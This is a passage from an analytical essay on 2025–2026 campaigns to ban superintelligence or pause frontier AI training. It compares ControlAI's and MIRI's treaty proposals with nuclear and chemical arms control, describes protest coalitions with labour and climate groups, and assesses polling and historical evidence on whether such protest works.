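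The comparison also works reasonably well for materials, at least for now. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier training needs advanced chips that very few factories can make. Governments can control both where they are made. But the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas nobody knows how many chips it would take to train a superintelligence, and the number falls as methods improve. Someone who stole a finished model could also copy it, unlike uranium.

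Detection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find traces of uranium enrichment by taking samples, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. A large data centre is easy to spot by its electricity use, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, told the second Lords debate that superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a bomb and be much easier to hide, so that North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it undetected. He is right that the purpose of a computation is easy to hide, but wrong about resources as of 2026, because frontier training takes huge numbers of scarce chips. More efficient methods could eventually change that.

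The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on commercial use. Bombs have no consumer market, and although nuclear power is a legitimate business, its fuel is normally enriched to about 5%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and inspectors can measure the difference. Under a ban on superintelligence, AI companies would still sell permitted systems, which would become more valuable as they got closer to the forbidden one, and there is no physical boundary between the two.

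Nuclear law is also less of a ban than Leahy's phrase suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that may keep their nuclear weapons, and four others have such weapons outside the treaty. ControlAI wants a ban that binds everyone, including governments, and its draft would apply to the British state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt cited in the Lords, is a closer model because it allows no member to keep chemical weapons. Hunt's other precedent was the British committee on embryo research under Baroness Warnock, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. This precedent shows that a country can set a limit before scientists are able to reach it, but researchers had little to gain by breaking that one.

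### The Statement on Superintelligence

ControlAI's demand resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

More than 800 public figures and researchers signed the statement at its launch, and the total later passed 100,000. The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People with little else in common could sign it partly because it is short. It does not set a computing limit, specify an enforcer or explain how to measure consensus.

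The conditions make the prohibition in effect a long pause, though harder to end than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Opinion polls could roughly measure public support. Scientific consensus is harder to reach, because researchers who disagree about whether a superintelligence can be controlled may have no safe way to test this. A small group of dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades, an outcome many of the signatories would probably accept.

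### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

MIRI has worked out in much more detail how states could enforce a ban. Its draft agreement, published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, far less than GPT-4 needed. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23, because otherwise a company could keep improving an old system indefinitely. People could still use existing models.

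Members would also have to find and register their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second of the kind that training normally uses, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone cheating with one small cluster would therefore progress slowly, but someone who linked many could go much faster. As in PauseAI's plan, monitoring would begin at the chip factories.

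Inspectors would check how the declared facilities used their chips and could demand access to suspicious sites. Members would also use their own intelligence services and protect whistleblowers. The draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training, since a better algorithm could make a dangerous model possible below the computing limit. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a small team can develop an algorithm with little equipment and inspectors would have to watch the researchers themselves.

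States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips from members and could face sanctions. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was heading towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. This might deter a small country, but a threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be hard to believe, because an attack could start a nuclear war. The agreement therefore depends on both countries joining willingly, which is why MIRI wants them to lead it.

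### Definition, power and defection

Ministers have a point when they say that superintelligence is hard to define. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that in January the British government told Hunt, in answer to a question, that both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence were debated. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban.

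Campaigners can reply that the law often forbids steps towards a harm before the harm occurs, and that regulators can measure computing power or test for hacking ability. But a clearer rule covers more systems. Under ControlAI's main definition, prosecutors would have to prove that a model could overpower the state when it had not yet done so. MIRI's computing limit is easy to apply, but it would forbid new models no more dangerous than those already on sale. Anyone who thinks the alternative is extinction should prefer the clearer rule, but should tell legislators that it would also stop much ordinary AI development.

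Enforcement would also give governments a lot of power. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could order a company that had broken no law to stop using a system for six months, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch. The home secretary would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, but the draft creates no special right of appeal, so companies would have to challenge an order through judicial review. MIRI's proposal would concentrate power internationally, since the United States and China would start with vetoes over the agreement.

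Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, warned in the same Lords debate that a small group controlling a superintelligence could leave most people politically powerless. That risk is a good reason to accept some new government powers, but it doesn't justify weak checks on them. An independent tribunal could hear appeals without making the ban much less effective.

The objection that rivals would defect is harder to answer. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought it was highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was in the White House. Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would constrain the West. Hunt had already argued that no country has an interest in losing control of its own weapons and infrastructure, and that enemies had agreed to arms treaties during the Cold War.

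Hunt's argument works only for governments that believe they would lose control. Markham assumed that whoever built superintelligence first would win, and a government that agreed with him would have a strong reason to cheat. Briefings could change some minds, but ControlAI has concentrated on legislators in democracies, and a treaty would also need China's leaders to agree. A British ban alone would bind Google DeepMind's London researchers but leave the company's competitors free to continue. The ban's main value would be diplomatic, because ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

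## Pull the Plug and Freeze AI: coalitions with labour and climate groups

ControlAI campaigns only on superintelligence and asks legislators for one thing. During 2026, other campaigners built broader coalitions, joining people who fear extinction with people angry about lost jobs, AI in schools, copied books and pictures, or data centres planned near their homes. This brought more people onto the streets, at least at first, but their demands were less clear.

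### The London march of 28 February 2026

According to Transformer, Pull the Plug began at the end of 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In *Let People Control AI*, the group describes itself as neither anti-technology nor anti-AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then vote. Governments normally treat the results as advice, so a binding assembly would be a big change.

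PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug planned the march together. Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, names three more organisers: Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. The climate movement joined partly through Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that was coordinating protests against data centres around Britain that weekend. Its *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) lists the march as one of these protests.

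The marchers walked from OpenAI's office past those of Meta and Google DeepMind to Google's. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they thought AI companies were copying their work and replacing them.

The partners described the demand differently. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning a pause that all the others joined and independent auditors checked. Global Action Plan wrote that the marchers had called on the government to fund citizens' assemblies. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer recalled a request to "pause long enough for people to decide together what we are building". That pause would end once the public had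 decided, which could happen much sooner than developers could show that their systems were safe and under democratic control, as PauseAI required.

Turnout is usually given as 300 or 500. Transformer explains that about 300 people were there at the peak, while Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen who had come to a PauseAI protest the summer before.

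At the meeting, people discussed their worries at about a dozen tables. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), a marcher describes sitting at a table where three people mainly feared extinction and three mainly feared other things. People at another table reported that they could all agree on one proposal, which was to let people hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

### Coxon's resignation and the September surge

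On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. The same day Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Campaigners had made such claims for years, but these came from a current employee and one who had just left.

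Others soon joined them. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 10 September that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published their own warnings over the next four days. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters gathered outside Downing Street on 16 September to demand tougher controls. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who had put her astrophysics degree on hold and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

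The alarm also reached Congress, where some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon's warning, and Alex Sobel introduced his in Britain on the day it appeared, so neither bill was a response to it. Coxon's resignation drew attention to proposals that already existed and led tens of thousands of people to join PauseAI's mailing lists.

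Some people on the left distrusted the whole episode. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast, and asked why politicians did not just use existing laws. This suspicion of the companies' motives matters for anyone building a coalition with labour groups, since many potential recruits are likely to share it, though it has no bearing on whether Hubinger's estimate is right.

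### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

A nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised the largest American attempt at a coalition with labour and climate groups. KQED reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it, and that it launched in August, before Coxon resigned. Its organisers drew on the September warnings in their campaign. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, its sign-up page, quoted Hubinger, Coxon, Gao, Amodei and Altman above complaints about stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate.

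Irreplaceable had 22 partners by the time it published a list of planned sites. They included the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group; National Nurses United, a union; Food & Water Watch, an environmental group; and Public Citizen, a consumer organisation. Stop the AI Race was also a partner, which gave the extinction campaigners a small place in the coalition. The planned sites included MIT and Johns Hopkins, but also campuses in Arkansas and Oklahoma and the small town of Leesburg, Georgia.

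On 20 October people gathered in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Bayview district, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. There is no reliable national total. If a typical site drew 25 to 50 people, the total was 1,250 to 2,500, although a few big campuses could have raised it a lot. National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members, so only a small share of the endorsing organisations' members can have joined the walkout.

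"Freeze" had no precise meaning. KQED describes the demand as a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress can set guardrails for how companies develop and use AI. Boston 25 News (2026), in *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, describes it as a national freeze with greater public oversight. It is unclear whether the freeze would stop only the training of more capable models, or also new data centres and new uses of AI in schools and workplaces. The organisers also do not seem to have settled what size of training run the freeze would cover, or what would end the freeze.

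Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the nuclear freeze campaign, which drew about a million people to Central Park in June 1982. That campaign had the much more definite demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. A national AI freeze would bind American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue. Stop the AI Race made its pledge conditional to avoid this problem.

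The longer-term programme in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is also slower than "Freeze AI Now" implies. Irreplaceable plans to recruit people in 2026, agree a shared agenda with labour, consumer and climate groups in 2027, and press candidates in the 2028 elections to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". A new president and Congress would then pass legislation, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This timetable is sensible for a union worried about layoffs, but too late for Rehman, who told Huck that extinction could come within two years.

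### The March Against the Machines, 5 December 2026

Pull the Plug reused the name of the February march for a protest in December, this time with Extinction Rebellion as its main partner, according to Mills. PauseAI had held its own march two weeks earlier, over the same route from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The two groups had marched together in February.

*Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), an account in the Socialist Workers Party's newspaper, describes hundreds of people marching with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A coachload of 35 people came from north Devon to oppose a data centre and battery site that the company XLinks plans to build near Great Torrington. XLinks says its cooling system would recirculate water and not drain local supplies. A local farmer and councillor said the site would still need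 billions of litres in a very dry year. Another speaker opposed a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London, saying people there needed housing more.

The organisers invited climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups to march in blocs. Religious groups also joined. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) supported the march and cited Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting human beings in the time of AI.

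Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* does not mention extinction, superintelligence or frontier training. Some marchers evidently had these issues in mind, since Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". The table compares the organisers' demands and main complaints with a pause on frontier training.

| Demand or complaint | What a pause on frontier training would do |
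|---|---|
| Regulate AI, with more democratic oversight | Meets it in part, because a pause is a regulation, but only for new frontier models |
| Hold binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Nothing; an assembly could vote for a pause or against one |
| Control the growth of data centres | Little; companies could keep building them to run existing models |
| Stop the theft of copyrighted work | Little; existing models would stay on sale, and developers could train smaller ones on the same material |
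| End surveillance, invasions of privacy and misinformation | Almost nothing, because today's systems cause them |
| Relieve pressure on public services | Almost nothing, for the same reason |

The government could meet most of these demands without slowing frontier training, and it could sign PauseAI's treaty and still leave nearly everyone in the December crowd dissatisfied. The closest overlap is in the first row, but the marchers did not say what the regulation should forbid.

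### Campaigns to stop data centres

A moratorium on data centres is a temporary ban on building new ones. Most campaigns for one concern "hyperscale" sites, which hold thousands of linked servers and can use as much electricity as a city. According to The Star's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026), Britain's energy regulator said that 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will probably never build many of them, but the applications alone are enough to alarm people living nearby.

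Scotland has come closest to a moratorium in Britain. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *FIRST MINISTER PRESSED FOR HYPERSCALE DATA CENTRE MORATORIUM* (2026) estimated that proposed sites would demand 4,749 to 5,249 megawatts, between 19% and 31% above Scotland's winter peak. In March 2026 Edinburgh's council rejected the first of these projects to reach a decision, a 213-megawatt site at the Gyle that accounted for about 4% of the proposed demand. The law firm CMS reports that the Scottish National Party's National Council backed a moratorium in July, but the government had not introduced one when the firm wrote.

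The Scottish Government has offered a "pause" on planning decisions and promised new national guidance by the end of the year. The Scottish Greens call the pause "far from watertight", because a developer has already applied to build a data centre in Dumfries and Galloway that may be the world's largest.

Campaigners at Westminster have achieved less. A motion on the UK Parliament website calls for a national moratorium, but MPs use such motions to record an opinion and rarely debate them. When the Green Party of England and Wales asked the government to "put the brakes" on data centres, ministers replied with conditions that would still allow developers to build. According to the campaign group Foxglove, they said that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan for clean power and use water responsibly.

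In the United States, protesters have focused on state governments as well as Congress. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital early in 2026. The biggest success may be in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul backed a one-year ban on data centre construction, though it is unclear how many projects the ban affects. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026), in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, object that America needs data centres to keep its lead in AI.

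When local campaigns block a data center, the developer may build it elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects, describes one such case in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*: a developer met opposition in Memphis and moved the project across the state line. The institute therefore wants statewide or federal moratoria. Campaigners have asked Congress for a national one, but the conservative climate group C3 argues that a blanket freeze would sacrifice investment and security, and that narrower rules on energy and water would be enough. C3's argument is strongest against a moratorium with no clear end, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an indefinite wait.

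### Limits on energy, capability and power

The coalition's demands about data centres would do the most to limit the use of energy and materials, but many would only delay it. The Scottish Parliament petition *Moratorium on planning applications for all hyperscale data centres* would end the halt once the government had assessed the effects, required an environmental assessment for every site and issued guidance. Developers could then build as much as planners allowed. Global Action Plan goes further in *data centres*, asking the government to decide how many data centres the country needs, what they are for and how much environmental harm is acceptable. This demand is the closest to degrowth in any of these campaigns, because it would put a lasting cap on the industry's size if the government enforced its decisions.

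PauseAI's "pause in principle" limits only the capability of models. It would save the electricity that companies would have used for larger training runs, but they could use the same chips to serve more customers. A moratorium on data centres could slow AI's progress because frontier training needs so much computing power, but only if it covered the places where companies train. A Scottish moratorium would make almost no difference to OpenAI, while an American one could hold back its next generation of models within a few years. Neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model in an existing data centre.

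Citizens' assemblies give people control over decisions, and members might vote for a pause, for cheaper AI in hospitals, or for both. PauseAI supporters who join the call for assemblies are therefore gambling on what members would conclude after hearing the evidence. Pull the Plug's discussions after its marches make the gamble look safer than it is, because people who have just marched against AI companies are not a representative sample of the public. One reply to *thoughts on the pause ai protest* makes this complaint, while another makes the modest defence that people learn from the meetings and are more likely to come back.

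Irreplaceable's slogan contains three different demands. "A say" means democratic control, "a slowdown" presumably means limiting AI capability, and "a stake" concerns who gets the money. None of them would necessarily limit energy use.

### Numbers, reach and a blurred demand

Lurken argues that campaigners can talk about both present harms and possible future disasters without pitting them against each other. PauseAI UK has mostly agreed. In *one year of pauseai uk*, Joseph Miller calls the February march a great success in bringing together two long-opposed camps, and describes worries about jobs and autonomous weapons as a stepping stone to worrying about extinction. A full-time PauseAI volunteer who replied to the disappointed marcher thought sharing the protest had brought in more people without weakening the message much.

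The evidence that coalitions increase turnout is weaker than it looked in February. PauseAI's own march in November drew about 1,000 people by its count, while the broader coalition drew "hundreds" in December. These figures are rough, and PauseAI had just gained thousands of supporters from the September alarm, but the comparison still suggests that an extinction campaign no longer needs partners to draw a crowd.

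Political reach is a better reason to form a coalition. A nurses' union can talk to members of Congress who would not meet an AI safety researcher, and residents of Great Torrington can put pressure on a council that has the power to refuse a building. Edinburgh's councillors stopped a data centre, while no protest outside a laboratory has stopped a training run. Councillors can refuse a building because of its water use or its effect on the neighbourhood, but they have no power over what a company trains elsewhere.

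Two people who came to the protest for different reasons each thought the other side's speeches had spoiled it. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest*, a marcher who wanted a global pause but was otherwise optimistic about AI described listening to a speaker who objected to nuclear power for data centres. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained that the talk of extinction was itself hype for AI and called it the basis for "the worst possible popular front".

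A mixed message also lets ministers satisfy some of the marchers by promising clean power and careful use of water, without restricting frontier training. To prevent this, the partners would have to agree beforehand on minimum demands that none of them would give up, but so far they have agreed only that AI should slow down.

These coalitions can also look partisan, particularly in the United States. Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the federal immigration agency. Republicans controlled Congress when the students walked out, and few of them would want to be seen helping such a coalition. In London, Royle reports, an organiser from Pull the Plug called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst", which would put off many Conservatives who might otherwise support a pause. The Statement on Superintelligence avoided this problem by making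 so few other demands that Steve Bannon could sign it. Opposition to data centres may be the best hope for a broad coalition that the right would accept, because farmers and residents' associations of any politics join it to protect their own land and water.

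## Whether protest of these kinds works

Protest can win attention, change public opinion or change policy, and a campaign may achieve one of these without the others. Crediting protesters with a change also requires considering what would have happened without them. AI has improved quickly since 2023, and that progress has itself alarmed people, so concern would probably have grown anyway.

The campaigns have been most successful at attracting attention. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Independent* covered a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, and Wynd Kaufmyn's jail term for blockading OpenAI made news in several countries. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI more sign-ups within days than its own work had in three years. PauseAI deserves some credit for giving those people a group to join. Its British organisers note that London has had larger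 AI protests than any other city. This might reflect their efforts, but London is also home to Google DeepMind and hundreds of AI safety researchers.

### What the public wants

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right". The question measures discomfort with the pace of AI, and someone could answer "too fast" while wanting only help for people who lose their jobs.

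Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 people about remedies in the same month, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of two other options or were undecided. PauseAI's demand is closest to the call to stop, but it requires a guarantee of safety, which is much harder to provide than an evaluation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

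Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of American voters opposed companies building it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The subject of the question probably explains much of the gap between this and Quinnipiac's 30%, since "powerful AI systems" could include products people already use. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as a middle option.

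Answers about extinction vary just as much with the wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds saw a moderate risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which only 27% called extinction likely. Campaigners who quote the 73% should not present it as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.

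The public agrees most about regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation. A legislator could satisfy nearly all of these people without voting for a pause.

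There is little sign that protest produced these opinions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in a survey that ended on 23 February, five days before the London march. YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in early May. Pew's figure is not strictly comparable with AP-NORC's 64% because Pew allowed people to answer "not sure", and 16% did. Still, nothing in these polls suggests a jump after the marches and warnings of September. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life, and the answers hardly changed. The warnings seem to have done more to mobilise people who were already worried than to persuade others.

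### Why few worried people march

Jain's poll partly explains this. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named it. But 2% of American registered voters is more than three million people, and AI marches in the United States have drawn hundreds at most, so even most of the voters who care intensely have not marched.

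Many people who worry about AI may be worried about something other than losing control of it. When a Quinnipiac poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Someone in the larger group who fears fraud or surveillance has no obvious reason to join a march about losing control of a superintelligence.

Others think the danger is remote or that somebody else will deal with it. Benjamin Schmidt abandoned a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign for PauseAI in Germany. In Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), he recalls thinking as a student that superintelligence was at least fifty years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that other people would take care of it if someone did. PauseAI also blames fatalism,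 the belief that nothing can stop the race. Each of these beliefs makes it reasonable for a frightened person to do nothing, particularly as joining a march takes up a Saturday and makes almost no difference to the outcome. Unions and churches overcome this problem because their members know each other and notice who is missing, but AI groups have few such networks so far.

### Crowds and legislators

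No government has paused frontier AI training. President Trump has resisted even a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. The campaigns' most concrete policy results, such as the bill that ControlAI drafted for a British MP, came from briefings and letters, not marches.

Marches may still make lobbying easier. PauseAI says that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at the group's conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. If many legislators are like her, they already accept the argument but lack a political reason to act on it, and a large crowd could give them one.

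There is good evidence that protests can influence elections and legislators, though it comes from a very different movement. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, which opposed taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Where it stayed dry, the local movement became stronger, members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards, and the Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, gaining more than one extra vote for each additional protester.

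Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and a major party was eager to adopt their demands. AI campaigners have never drawn a crowd of more than about a thousand, and 39% of Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Tea Party study is therefore some evidence that large AI marches would matter, but much weaker evidence about small ones.

### Disruption and the radical flank

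Blockades get more coverage per person than marches, but they also annoy people. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants read about protesters who used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and sympathy for its cause in five.

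A disruptive group might nevertheless help a milder one by making it look reasonable. Radicals' effect on support for moderates is called the radical flank effect, and it can be positive or negative. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that varied. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, people identified more with the moderates and supported them more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. Participants rated the groups immediately after reading a short text, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts, or survives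 months of news coverage that mixes the groups up.

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The researchers did not find a matching rise in support for climate policies.

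The design is stronger than two polls of different people because it followed the same individuals, but everyone in Britain could see the news, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The UN climate conference in Egypt also opened the day before the disruption began and might have improved the standing of environmental charities by itself.

Violence is riskier. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Using rainfall much as the Tea Party study did, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's election.

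Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI protest. If the climate findings carry over, Stop AI's blockades would make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI slightly more so. But the contrast only helps PauseAI if people have heard of both groups and can tell them apart. In Britain, nearly everyone had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, reporters linked the suspect to PauseAI's chat server, which made the lawful group look more radical, the opposite of what happened in the experiments. Even a real gain of two or three points would help PauseAI little, because Americans already favour slowing AI down by a wide margin, but few of them put the issue first.

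### The nuclear freeze

The campaign whose aims were closest to those of the AI groups had a much larger following. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a joint American and Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons in 1980. The campaign began with town meetings and local ballots. In November 1982, five months after the Central Park rally, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149.

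Within weeks the same House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. Walter Mondale supported the freeze when he ran for president in 1984, and he lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Polls had shown large majorities for a freeze throughout, but most of those people voted on other issues, as most people worried about AI do now.

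The campaign may have had more influence on how Reagan dealt with Moscow. He began his presidency hostile to arms control, softened his language in January 1984, and in 1987 signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives peace movements in America and Europe much of the credit, while Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up. Under either account, the treaty probably depended on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted an agreement. Protest seems to have made talks politically attractive before then.

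AI campaigners face a harder task than the nuclear freeze movement did. In 1983, two governments owned nearly all nuclear weapons, and satellites could count their missile silos. Frontier AI models are developed by private companies, which sell them to the public and could hide a training run more easily than a government could hide a silo. Voters in the 1980s had also seen photographs of Hiroshima. But the AI campaigners' task is easier in one respect, because nobody yet depends on superintelligence, whereas the freeze asked armies to give up weapons they already knew how to build.

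### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food won much more, in about three years. British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996 two supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and customers bought some 1.8 million cans. In November 1996 the first American shipments of Monsanto's GM soya arrived, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. Greenpeace and other groups blocked ships, pulled up trial crops and campaigned against Monsanto by name.

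Campaigners against GM food put pressure on shops before governments. The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed in 1999, along with the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would oppose any new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to block an approval. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few.

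*Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023), Charlie Harrison's study of this campaign, concludes that public mobilisation was a major cause of the moratorium and that it succeeded quickly against a well-funded industry. The study also stresses that shocking events brought people into the movement. This is encouraging for PauseAI, which expects alarming events in AI to drive its own growth. But such events also make it harder to tell how much the protests themselves achieved. Mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators before the soya arrived, and shoppers might have turned against GM food with less campaigning by Greenpeace.

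The tactics do not fit the experiments on extreme protest very well. In 1999 Greenpeace activists led by Peter Melchett, a member of the House of Lords, destroyed part of a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They argued that they were protecting neighbouring crops from the maize's pollen, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage the following year. Their action removed some of the plants they objected to, which made it easier to defend than Stop AI's chain on the doors of an empty office. The public also sympathised with them about GM crops, which may matter more than the tactic.

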